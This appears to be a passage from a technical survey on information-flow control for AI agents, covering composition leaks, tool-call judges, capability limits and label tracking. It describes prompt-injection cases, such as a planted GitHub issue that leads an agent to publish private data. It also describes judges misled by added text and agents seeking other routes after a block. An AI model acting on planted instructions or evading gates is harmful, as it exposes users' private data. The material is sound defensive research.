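In the webmail example, the low copy receives a blank value instead of the email. It still requests the image, but the address contains nothing from the email. The high copy receives the real email, and the system discards its request to the outside server. If the program asks the user to confirm something, the high copy waits and reuses the answer given to the low copy, so the user answers only once.

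Every program is noninterferent when run this way, because the copy that produces the low outputs never receives the high inputs. A program that was already noninterferent behaves as before, provided that it finishes. This is consistent with the limits on monitors, because the system replaces the outputs that could have leaked without deciding whether the program leaks. A monitor that can only stop a program can't replace its outputs.

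Devriese and Piessens measured the extra time and memory needed for two secrecy levels on a dual-core computer, using benchmark programs written to compare browsers' JavaScript engines. Running the copies one after the other at least doubled the running time of most programs but used little extra memory. Running them in parallel added 2% to 25% to the running time and 50% to 100% to the memory use. One test program, which spent much of its time waiting for inputs and outputs, ran faster than normal because the two copies could wait at the same time. More secrecy levels require more copies.

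A program that leaks will behave differently. If it accidentally sends private data to a statistics site, the site now receives dummy data, which Devriese and Piessens consider the right result. Other programs may hang, for example when the high copy waits for an answer that the low copy never requests. Their proofs cover only a simple language without randomness, and they note that randomness makes noninterference harder to define and enforce.

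For the scheduling assistant, the low copy would receive the request and a list of free slots, and would write the proposal. Another copy with the full calendar could write private notes for the user. Trusted software has to extract the list first, because a low copy given a blank calendar would have no times to offer. *Secure Multi-Execution*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, extends the technique to policies with declassification. Simulatable auditing keeps refusals from leaking information in much the same way, by basing them only on what the person asking already knows.

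Pandey and colleagues describe this as prevention, and say it requires an extra execution and gives up any use the assistant could have made of the reasons. Suppose the user likes to have an hour to herself after an interview. The copy that writes the proposal doesn't know about the interview, so it may offer that hour unless she marks it as busy. If the model chooses at random, the other copy may prefer a different slot, so it has to read the sent message before it can tell her when the meeting is.

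### Deciding what the assistant may use and reveal

An auditor who compares runs needs both *D* and α, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them for a realistic task can take substantial human judgement. The theorem holds for every choice, but the choice determines which differences count as leaks.

Their own audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first found a statistically significant leak. When they read the messages, they saw that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. The analysis software had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition, and α excludes wording, so they withdrew the finding. But an assistant that greeted colleagues with "Hi" on ordinary days and "Hello" on interview days would also pass an audit that ignores wording. An auditor who counted every difference in wording would catch this code but would also have to investigate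 many accidental differences.

Secure multi-execution doesn't need α. The low copy has no access to the reasons, so they can't affect its greeting or its choice of slot. Devriese and Piessens also prevent leaks through timing by never letting the low copy wait for the high one.

The owner still has to choose *D*, and it must cover everything the low copy reads. If the user marks interviews as "tentative" and the list of free slots shows tentative entries separately, the list reveals the interviews. The assistant may also read her inbox to learn who is coming to the meeting, and the inbox may contain a message from the person she is interviewing.

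## Agents that chain permitted tool calls

The scheduling assistant needs only a calendar, an inbox and a way to send messages. Many owners also give their agents access to files, contacts, a web browser and a payment service, because they can't predict what the next task will require. Each tool may be sensible to allow, but an agent with ten tools can make 100,000 different sequences of five calls, without counting the choices of what to read or whom to write to.

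Nobody can review in advance every sequence of tool calls an agent might make, because the agent usually chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one. In an ordinary program, the developer fixes the order of operations, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether private data could reach the network.

Some of those results contain text from strangers, such as incoming mail and web pages. A stranger's letter wouldn't make the clerk in the army office look up a salary and send it back, but a prompt injection in one of these results may make an agent do the equivalent.

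Inference also takes less time and effort than it used to. The clerk had to notice that the two tables fitted together, whereas a language model reads all the results for a task side by side and may connect them without being asked. Yip and Levitt considered a user who retrieves a lot of overlapping data suspicious, but this warning sign is less useful for agents, which may do the same in the course of ordinary work.

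### What can go wrong

The table gives an everyday example of each of the main outcomes.

| Outcome | Example | Why each call passes |
|---|---|---|
| Private data reach an outsider | An agent looks for a missing refund in a bank statement, then writes to the shop and attaches the whole statement | It may read the user's statements and may write to shops |
| The agent reveals a private fact that it inferred | An agent prepares an expense report for the user's manager and mentions that the user seems to be looking for another job | Each source it read is permitted, and none mentions a job search |
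| Data are lost or damaged | To free up space, an agent deletes photos that are also in a backup, then deletes the old backup | It may delete photos that have a copy, and may delete old backups |

The bank statement example fits Schneider's pattern of reading and then sending, but refusing every message after a read would stop the agent from asking the shop about the refund. Whether the message does harm depends on its contents.

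In an example from *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent only for an expense report, and no attacker is involved. The agent reads the user's bank statement, calendar, contacts and search history. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch appointment, a contact card that identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and a search about whether non-compete clauses are valid.

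*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, uses the term "composition" for disclosures that result only from combining two or more responses. It calls this the outcome most specific to agents and the one that single-step controls address least.

The photos need a check on the current state that looks for a remaining copy before allowing each deletion. Damage can also build up over many edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from coding to music notation. The strongest models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. The errors were few and severe, so comparing each version with the previous one might have caught many of them. If the damage had been spread evenly, it would have been about 1.4% per interaction, which a check on single edits might have tolerated.

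### Facts that no single source contains

Qiao and colleagues built TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 synthetic tasks, to measure how often agents reveal facts that they inferred. Let *I* be the user's request, *S* a sensitive conclusion that the task doesn't need, and *o*₁ to *o*ₙ the results of the tool calls. A task belongs in the set if

- no single result *o*ᵢ, together with *I*, is enough to support *S*, and
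- some combination of two or more results, together with *I*, is enough.

Language models decided what counted as "enough" by following a written standard, not by logical proof. People checked a sample of 30% of the tasks.

The team worked backwards from each conclusion, splitting it into two to five fragments and putting each fragment in a tool result that also held something the task required. Denying the agent any of these sources would therefore stop the task. The agent had six tools, and each returned a stored record instead of live data.

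The team tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On average they completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The lowest disclosure rate for any model was 86.4%. Disclosure rose with the number of sources the agent had to combine.

| Sources needed | Tasks completed | Answers that revealed the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% |
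| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% |

An outsider would probably find it harder to assemble five fragments than two. Here the agent gathered all the fragments because its task required it to read every source.

The researchers tried three different instructions on four of the models, each telling them to disclose only what the task or the law allowed. The most effective instruction lowered the rate only from 89.4% to 86.7%. When the same models could reason before answering, the most effective instruction lowered it from 81.4% to 69.8%. Additional training of one model reduced its rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of 500 tasks, and the model completed almost as many tasks as before.

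Qiao and colleagues point out that the 88.6% does not estimate how often assistants reveal secrets in practice, because every task contains a secret and all the evidence for it. The results are still good evidence that models can't be relied on to leave an inference out of an answer when the task doesn't need it.

A later study with a different design found much lower rates. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that store notes from earlier conversations. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The agent later gets an ordinary request, such as a packing list for the appointment, that doesn't require mentioning counselling.

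The study tested six memory systems on 288 synthetic cases, with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, writing all the answers. The agent stated the complete private fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It did so in 22.9% of cases when given the full text of all conversations, and never when given no history.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Yang and colleagues counted a case only if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. They also told the model not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. Their model was much worse at the tasks, completing at most about 20% of them with any of the memory systems. A rate from either study therefore depends heavily on how the researchers built the tasks.

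Yang and colleagues also removed shared identifiers and other clues that connected the notes, but left the service, place and date readable. This could change whether the agent stated the complete fact. As with the secret contract between the company and the agency, the link itself needs protection, and a filter that searches notes for sensitive words doesn't check for links.

### Leaks through search queries

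An agent can also reveal private information before it writes any answer. Companies use research agents that read internal documents and search the web in the same task. Anyone who can see the searches, such as the search provider, may be able to work out what the documents contain.

Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MosaicLeaks* with 1,001 chains of questions about three invented companies. In one example, an agent makes two searches about the growth in a grocery chain's online traffic in 2020. The company's internal documents put the growth at 15%, and the next question depends on that figure, so the agent searches for something else that involves 15%. Someone who sees all three searches can guess how much the traffic grew.

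In the tests, a second language model acted as the observer and saw only the searches. A task counted as a leak if the observer worked out at least part of a private fact. The researchers then trained the agent, a small model called Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways.

| Version of the agent | Chains solved | Chains with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| trained to solve the chains | 59.3% | 51.8% |
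| trained to solve the chains and avoid leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training the agent only for success made the leaks worse, partly because it learned to search more. Instructing the original model to protect private information reduced its leak rate only to 25.5%.

The training that worked used a penalty for searches that add to what earlier ones have revealed. A classifier estimates the probability *P* that a set of searches leaks something. If *w* is the latest batch of searches and *W* is the recent searches including *w*, the penalty is

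max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5))

Suppose the earlier searches have a leak probability of 0.3 and the new batch raises it to 0.8. The penalty is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A second penalty applies to batches that leak on their own, and training uses the larger of the two. This resembles query auditing but relies on an estimate instead of a proof.

The trained agent made more searches per chain than the original (5.1 versus 3.8) but named the company in fewer of them (16.8% versus 42.9%). It had mostly learned to remove the link between the subject and the company.

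Gurung and colleagues describe the test as a kind of upper bound on leakage, because the observer sees every search for a task in order and nothing else. A real search provider might see only some of them, mixed with searches from other tasks. But a better observer would find more leaks. On 100 of the chains, the usual observer found leaks from the privacy-trained agent in 7.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3%. A low leak rate therefore holds only for the observer in the test, whereas a differential privacy guarantee holds for any observer.

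### Fourteen office requests

Some agent systems plan before they act. One model, the orchestrator, divides a request into subtasks and hands them to other agents. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues studied such plans in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, presented at a 2026 AAAI symposium.

In one scenario, an employee asks for the company's board to have live customer account figures on their personal devices. The orchestrator plans to extract the customer records, convert them for a reporting service and publish them there with automatic updates. Each subtask is routine office work, but together they put personal data on an outside service without the data protection agreement that company policy requires.

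Ahad and colleagues studied 14 scenarios in finance, information security and personnel. They used a language model to word the requests and selected wordings that sounded legitimate and were likely to pass filters. The orchestrator, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, divided each request into three subtasks. The researchers report that 10 of the 14 requests (71%) led to plans that broke policy, although every subtask passed six kinds of classifier.

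The detailed results are less clear than this headline. The researchers compared the plans with eight harmless ones.

| Check | Flags in the 14 scenarios | Flags in the 8 harmless plans |
|---|---|---|
| four classifiers for harmful or toxic text | 0 of 42 subtasks | 0 of 24 subtasks |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 16 of 42 subtasks | 7 of 24 subtasks |
| PromptGuard, which looks for prompt injection | 11 of 14 plans | 8 of 8 plans |
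| fixed rules that follow data through the whole plan | 12 of 14 plans | 0 of 8 plans |

For the headline result, a subtask passed if two of the four classifiers in the first row let it through. WildGuard flagged many subtasks, but it was little better than chance at telling violating ones from harmless ones. PromptGuard was no better at separating the two groups of plans.

The classifiers also weren't looking for breaches of company policy. When the researchers asked a language model to examine the subtasks one by one, it found a violation in a single subtask in all 14 scenarios. In most cases, a check that knew the policy might have caught the problem without seeing the whole plan. The paper proves that no better classifier of single subtasks can close the gap, but the proof assumes that each subtask really is safe on its own, and most of the paper's examples don't seem to meet that condition.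 The table of individual scenarios marks nine confirmed cases instead of ten because the violation in the tenth was visible in one subtask.

The sample is also very small. With only 14 requests, the true rate could lie anywhere between 42% and 92%, even if the sample were random. It was not random, because the scenarios and wordings were meant to produce violations. With wordings that the researchers wrote themselves, the rate was 44% across 16 scenarios. With a weaker orchestrator it was 36%, and Ahad and colleagues conclude that better planners may make the problem worse. Language models simulated the agents throughout, and the researchers have not tested live systems.

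### The plan verifier

Ahad and colleagues propose having a language model, Mistral-7B, check each complete plan before any agent starts work. The model must quote any policy clause that the plan violates. Because it checks the subtasks together, it can detect that the first fetches customer records and the third publishes them outside the company.

The verifier flagged all 10 confirmed violations, but this was guaranteed because the study counted a violation as confirmed only if the verifier had flagged it. In the other four scenarios, the verifier was uncertain and quoted no clause. But the researchers had designed each scenario around a specific clause, another language model rated all four plans as policy violations, and the fixed rules flagged three of them. If all four plans did break policy, the verifier caught 10 of 14 violations.

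The verifier's confidence in its flags also varied, from 0.12 to 0.96. Ahad and colleagues recommend automatically rejecting plans flagged with confidence above 0.85 and sending doubtful ones to a person. Under that rule, the system would have rejected four of the ten plans and sent the other six to a person.

The verifier raised no false alarms on the eight harmless plans, but with so few plans, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 31%. It also cleared five rule-abiding versions of the requests on which the other model had raised false alarms. Including those lowers the limit to about 21%, so the verifier could still block one legitimate request in five. The harmless plans were probably easy cases, since the researchers wrote them to use summary figures, internal channels and named subsets of data.

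### What a judge can see

A plan verifier also can't react to tool results, because it runs before there are any. An agent that decides each call as it goes has no complete plan to verify. Other judges check different parts of a run.

| What the judge reads | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| one proposed call | a forbidden tool, recipient or amount | harm from a combination of calls |
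| the plan | a harmful combination of planned steps | harm that depends on what the tools return |
| the calls and results so far | a combination that the next call would complete | harm that a later call will cause |
| the finished run | harm visible anywhere in the run | nothing visible, but it is too late to prevent harm |
| the final answer | a private fact in the answer | everything the agent did before answering |

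These judges read one run at a time, so none could detect that the scheduling assistant tends to offer a different slot when it sees a confidential interview.

A judge that sees only the final answer can be badly misled, because an intermediate step can make a run unsafe even when the final text looks harmless (*TRACE*, 2026). Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found many such cases in *Mind the GAP*, a test of six models in regulated fields such as medicine and finance. Even with instructions to check that each action was authorised, the models attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final text in 219 runs.

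Researchers have therefore begun to build tests and judges for complete runs. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes two such tests, TraceSafe and ATBench, and a model called AgentDoG that assesses an agent's whole sequence of actions. Such a judge is useful for audits, but the agent may already have sent the email by the time the judge assesses the last call.

Context matters even for a single call. Ray showed a judge two versions of each of 123 tool calls. In one version, the user gave the instruction for the call, and in the other, the same words appeared in a tool's result, where a stranger might have planted them. A judge that ignored the source would rate the tool-result version as more suspicious in half of the pairs. A very small model did so in exactly 50%, a larger one in 56% and the largest in 97%.

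A judge also needs to know which combinations are forbidden. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), Ravindran and Deochake gave a language model explicit rules about unsafe combinations, such as reading sensitive data and then connecting to the network. The model, a logic program and a set of hand-written checks each classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Removing the rules on combinations, along with rules for comparing a tool's behaviour with its description, made the results much worse. With only 20 scenarios, the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

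### Missed violations and false blocks

A gate that relies on a language model's judgement will make mistakes. The model usually scores each proposed call, and the gate blocks calls that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless calls.

Ray uses a classical result in statistics to show that a single decision with fixed information has a best possible trade-off between the two errors. Adding more judges or wrapping them in more software can't improve on it if they all use the same information. More information about the run can improve the best trade-off and never makes it worse.

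To see what this costs in practice, Ray gave 23 language models the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. He then chose thresholds with a method that guarantees a maximum average rate of missed violations. If a threshold misses *k* out of *n* known violations, the method accepts it for a target rate δ only if

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ δ

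With a target of 5%, the only acceptable threshold for every model was one that blocked everything. This happened because there were too few violations, so it isn't evidence that the models were bad judges. Ray set each threshold using half of the instructions, which included only 17 or 18 violations. Even if a judge misses none of them, the method's bound on the miss rate is at least 1/19, or about 5.3%. The method needs at least 19 known violations for a 5% guarantee.

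With a 10% target, the threshold has to catch all 17 or 18 violations, because a single miss would push the left side of the inequality above 10%. For one model, Gemma-2-9B, this threshold missed 1% of violations in the other half of the data but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. With a 20% target, the model missed 13.8% of violations, though the true rate could be as high as 26%. Ray tested instructions without tool results or earlier steps, so a judge with more context might do better.

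The requirement becomes stricter over a long run. If an agent makes 20 calls and the owner wants at most a 5% chance that any violation gets through, the owner can guarantee this by allowing each call a 0.25% miss rate. By the formula, that takes at least 399 known violations, and the judge must catch all of them. Ray shows that an owner can avoid this per-call requirement by setting the threshold on complete runs, if those runs resemble the ones in real use.

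An attacker can mislead the judges by adding to the text they read. In a further test, Ray added one short passage without changing the underlying violation, and the miss rate of eight of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. A threshold set on ordinary violations therefore isn't guaranteed to work on text written to mislead the judge.

### What the agent does after a block

These calculations assume that the gate's decisions don't affect what the agent proposes next. In practice, after a refusal, an agent may give up, ask the user or look for another way to do the same thing.

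Ray shows why this matters with two imaginary agents that each make two calls. Each agent's first call breaks the policy half the time. If the gate allows the first call, the second is always harmless. The judge can't tell harmful calls from harmless ones, so a gate that must let no violation through has to block every call that might be one, including both agents' first calls.

After the refusal, agent A makes a harmless second call, which the gate can allow. Agent B tries a different call that breaks the policy half the time, so the gate has to block that as well. On average, the gate blocks half a harmless call per run for agent A and one for agent B. But without a gate the two agents behave identically, so nobody could use records of ungated runs to distinguish them.

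Ray then looked for such reactions in real runs. He ran 389 AgentDojo tasks with and without two of the gates from his earlier experiment, a strict one that had blocked most calls and a lenient one that had blocked far fewer.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded only without the gate | Attacks that succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| strict | 34 | 5 |
| lenient | 29 | 22 |

Ray takes the right-hand column as proof that blocking changes the agent's later behaviour. But some of these attacks may reflect ordinary variation between runs, unless the agent behaves identically each time it repeats a task without a gate. Either way, the lenient gate's net reduction of seven attacks could easily be due to chance. Counting only the 29 attacks it stopped would make it seem effective.

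Cartagena and Teixeira appear to have found the opposite. Blocking forbidden calls reduced the amount of private data leaked in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often as before. However, the study recorded only whether a model attempted at least one forbidden call during a run. A model learned about the block only by making such an attempt, and by then the run already counted, so this measure could hardly have shown a change in what the models did after a refusal.

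A gate can account for these reactions if it keeps a record of what it has already refused. Ray compared gates for an invented agent that may retry after a block, with the chance of a violation limited to 5% per run. The penalty for blocking harmless calls was 0.55 for the best gate that used the whole history of the run, 0.86 for the best gate that used only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for the best single fixed threshold.

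## Limiting tool combinations and tracking data through an agent

A language model that checks each tool call will miss some violations, and nobody can list every harmful sequence in advance. An owner can instead limit which abilities an agent has in one session, or attach labels to data and allow or block each call based on the labels of the data it would use. Both methods use fixed rules and don't depend on judging what a message means.

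### Three abilities that are dangerous together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three may read a stranger's text and follow an instruction in it to fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

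A single set of tools can supply all three. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes an attack on the tools that connect agents to GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. A user asks the agent to deal with a public repository's issues, which are reports that other people can post. An attacker has posted an issue telling the agent to read all of the project author's repositories and add a chapter about the author to the project's public front page. The agent finds personal information in a private repository and publishes it. The access key the user gave the agent permitted every call.

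Meta published a similar guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, later in 2025. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting files. The table shows which risks remain with each choice.

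| Ability withheld | An agent that remains possible | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| private data | reads web pages and posts summaries on a public site | a planted instruction makes it post something harmful |
| untrusted content | writes reports from company files and emails them | it includes something the recipient shouldn't see |
| sending or changing anything | reads the user's inbox and summarises it for her | a planted instruction makes the summary misleading |

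The second row covers mistakes such as the agent attaching a whole bank statement to a question about a refund. These mistakes can happen without an attacker, so a rule designed against planted instructions doesn't address them.

The rules also exclude some of the most useful agents. An inbox contains private data and text from strangers, so an assistant that reads mail already has two of the abilities, and replying requires the third. A stateful check could let an agent use any two abilities and refuse the third, which takes only three bits of memory. This would help an agent that sometimes browses the web and sometimes reads private files, but not the mail assistant, which uses two abilities when it opens the first message and so couldn't reply.

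### Refusing tool sets before a session starts

In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) check an agent's whole set of tools before the agent makes any call. (This is Chris Schneider of Microsoft AI, not Fred Schneider, who analysed execution monitoring.) Each tool has a policy that gives its secrecy level (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether it sends data outside the organisation, which parts of the network it may run in and how long a session may last.

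The system combines the policies by taking the strictest value. The session gets the highest secrecy level of any tool, the shortest time limit, and only those parts of the network that every tool may use. Adding a tool can therefore tighten the combined policy but never loosen it. The system refuses a set that contains both a tool for Confidential data and a tool that sends data outside. In clearance mode, the default, it also requires all tools in the set to have the same secrecy level. An alternative, taint mode, drops that requirement.

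Schneider and colleagues tried every combination of 16 policies, which between them covered 32 tools.

| Combination | Total | Refused in clearance mode | Refused in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| two policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| three policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

These percentages depend on how the 16 policies are spread over the levels, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. The policy for sending email conflicts with all the others. The remaining 15 form groups of six, four, three and two, and clearance mode permits only pairs from the same group, so it permits 15 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 25 pairs out of 120. If the company had put most of its tools on one level, the same method would have refused far fewer pairs.

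The figures also don't show how many of the refused combinations were dangerous. The catalogue lists file reading as Confidential and the tool for asking the user a question as Internal, so in clearance mode an agent can't do both in one session, although neither tool sends anything outside the company. Taint mode permits this pair and still keeps all data above the Public level away from tools that send data out. Both modes refuse to combine the email tool with any other policy, so an agent could not read a file and email a summary, even to a colleague who is allowed to open the file.

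Checking tools in pairs is not always enough. Suppose one tool may run on the office and laboratory networks, a second on the laboratory and cloud networks, and a third on the office and cloud networks. Any two of them share a network, but no network is open to all three. Schneider and colleagues therefore combine the policies of the whole set. Of their rules for combining policies, only the network rule can produce a conflict that checking pairs would miss. Their system also forbids combining access to private data with a way to send data out, whether or not the agent reads untrusted text. This is stricter than Willison's advice, but it also prevents the mistake with the bank statement.

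A second phase runs during the session. The system looks up the level of each item the agent opens and keeps track of the highest level so far. In one demonstration, an agent reads public documents, queries employees' salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The system blocks the upload and ends the session. In another, the system allows an agent that has read only public material to post a summary to the messaging service Slack. But the catalogue counts the document reader and the database tool as Confidential whatever they open, so the first phase would have refused the tool sets in both demonstrations. An owner who wants the finer decisions of the second phase has to relax the first.

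Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by pointing out that an owner can correct a policy that blocks honest work, but can't undo a leak. They counted combinations but ran no real tasks, so the study doesn't show how much honest work the system would block.

### Forbidden sequences and unsafe combinations

An owner can also leave the tool set unchanged and forbid particular sequences of actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps an ordered history of the types of action in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden sequence, such as sending a message after reading a file. The infrastructure around the agent stores the history, so nothing the model writes can reset it. The user's stated purpose may lift the ban on certain pairs of actions, but only before the session starts, so an instruction planted in a later tool result can't lift it.

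The proof in *Bounded Agents* guarantees that the monitor enforces the list, but the list may be incomplete. With ten types of action, there are 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples of different types to consider. Action types alone also don't record which data the agent read. Ravindran and Deochake's rules take data flow into account. In one of their cases, the agent may use both a database tool and a GitHub project management tool, but the system refuses the second call because it would put database records into an update outside the company.

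*Unsafe Only in Combination*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tries to measure how much of the risk comes from the combination itself. Its test, CCL-Bench, turns tasks from existing security benchmarks into matched versions that differ in the agent's abilities. A standard way to measure such an interaction uses the attack success rate *r* for every subset of the abilities. With untrusted text *U*, private data *P* and a way to send *S*, the three-way interaction is

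r(*UPS*) − r(*UP*) − r(*US*) − r(*PS*) + r(*U*) + r(*P*) + r(*S*) − r(none)

Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time with all three abilities, 2% of the time with any two, and never with fewer. The three-way interaction is then 40 − (3 × 2) = 34 percentage points, so a test of pairs would miss nearly all of the risk.

The paper's defence, CAPSPLIT-IB, stores each unsafe combination as a weighted link between several abilities. When a tool call would complete one of these combinations, the defence makes the least disruptive change to the call. Across tasks from AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, it reduced the average attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%. The paper's claim to outperform defences that track data flows is limited to tasks that depend on context.

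### Following a label through a chain

Rules about an agent's abilities don't account for which data it actually used. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry pay figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. Suppose salaries must stay inside the company and the list includes outsiders. A monitor that tracks labels would handle the steps as follows.

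| Call | Label on the result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| read the salary spreadsheet | high, because the file is high | allow |
| fetch the industry figures | low, because anyone can read them | allow |
| summarise both | high, because one of the inputs is high | allow |
| email the summary to the list | none, because the call doesn't run | refuse, because outsiders may see only low data |

A memoryless check on the email tool would compare the recipient with a list of permitted addresses and might allow the message. The label records the one fact about the past that the monitor needs. The monitor doesn't read the summary, so rewording it can't change the decision, but the monitor would also refuse a summary that mentioned only the industry figures.

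*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses finer labels that list who may read each item. Only people on both lists may read anything made from two items. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of the two. The agent can email the summary to Ben but not to Ana, although Ana may open the first file.

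Labels can also record whether data is trusted. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues combine two rules. The agent may take an action with real consequences, such as a payment, only if it chose that action using trusted data alone, which stops a stranger's email from causing a payment. It may send a message only to people who are on the reader list of every piece of data in the message, which limits what an attacker can steal if he does influence the agent.

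### Lists of destinations that can only shrink

In ChainCaps, each value carries a list of the things that may still happen to it, which Jiang and colleagues call its budget. An entry names an operation and its scope, such as writing to one folder or sending to one web address. If a tool *t* makes a new value *y* from the values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the new budget is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

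Pass(*t*) is the longest list that the owner allows for anything the tool produces. Suppose the agent may show salaries on the user's screen or write them to the finance folder, and may do anything with the industry figures. The summary may then go to the screen or the finance folder. If the agent passes it through a translation tool whose results may only go to the screen, the translation may go only to the screen. No later tool can add email to the list. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the monitor allows a send without a special exemption, that send was on the original list of every source that contributed to the message.

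The lists also make varied policies easier to write. With ten kinds of destination, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of permitted destinations. A system that gives each value a single label would need a different label for each set, whereas a list needs ten yes-or-no entries.

Jiang and colleagues put the monitor between the agents and their tools and ran 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, three times each, with five models. Without the monitor, attacks succeeded in 25.2% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model. With it, they succeeded in 0% to 4.8%, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The monitor added about 0.13 milliseconds to a typical call. The tasks concentrate on harmful combinations, so the rates without the monitor are a poor guide to ordinary office work.

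They also replayed recorded attacks against an imitation of Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attacks and the imitation blocked 16.1%. The imitation gave each value a single simple label, while Fides itself also allows reader lists, so the results compare two kinds of policy and don't rank the finished systems.

### Labels that spread too far

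A language model reads its whole conversation before it writes the next message, and a monitor can't determine which parts influenced the result. The safe assumption is that all of them did. Under that assumption, everything an agent writes after reading a confidential file is treated as confidential, even if it is unrelated to the file, and every decision it makes after reading an email from a stranger is treated as untrusted.

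Costa and colleagues added label checks to a simple agent based on GPT-4o and ran it on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, without any attack. The share of tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0% for Slack and from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking.

Restarting with an empty conversation removes the accumulated labels. ChainCaps can do this between tasks, and it reduced wrongful blocks from 45% to 20% on a set of difficult harmless scenarios. Another approach tries to identify the earlier messages the answer needs and rewrites the answer from those alone. The new answer inherits fewer labels, but the model has to do extra work.

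Some tasks can't avoid the spread because they require the agent to act on outside text. In an example from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a user asks an agent to log in to a website, and the site tells it to fetch a code from the user's mailbox and enter it on a confirmation page. A rule that no outside text may influence an action would block the login.

### Planning without reading untrusted text

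CaMeL and Fides limit the spread by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The idea comes from Willison's Dual LLM pattern. The system puts a tool's result into a named variable, and the planning model sees only the name. If the plan requires reading the contents, a quarantined model reads them. That model can't call tools, so a planted instruction may corrupt its answer but can't make it send anything.

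Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise her last three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner requests the emails, and the system stores them as variable 1 and gives the planner only that name. The planner then calls the quarantined model to summarise variable 1, and the system stores the result as variable 2. Finally, the planner calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and variable 2. A planted line in one of the emails could distort the summary but not change its recipient, because the planner never receives that line.

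In CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole plan as a program from the user's request alone. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that the plan therefore can't depend on what the tools return. Fides is more flexible. It hides only the parts of a tool result whose labels are stricter than the conversation's, and stores them in variables. The planner may open a variable if it needs to, and the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

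Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with an attack that uses knowledge of the agent's tools. They counted 152 successful attacks against a simple agent without label checks and none against Fides with the checks. The simple agent with the same checks also stopped every attack, so hiding the data mainly helps the agent finish its work. The table gives the share of tasks that the GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

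| Tasks | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent, label checks | Fides, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides recovers some of the performance lost to the checks, except on the travel tasks. There, the policy lets an agent use many tools after reading untrusted data, so hiding the data in variables only makes the tasks harder. GPT-4o often confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

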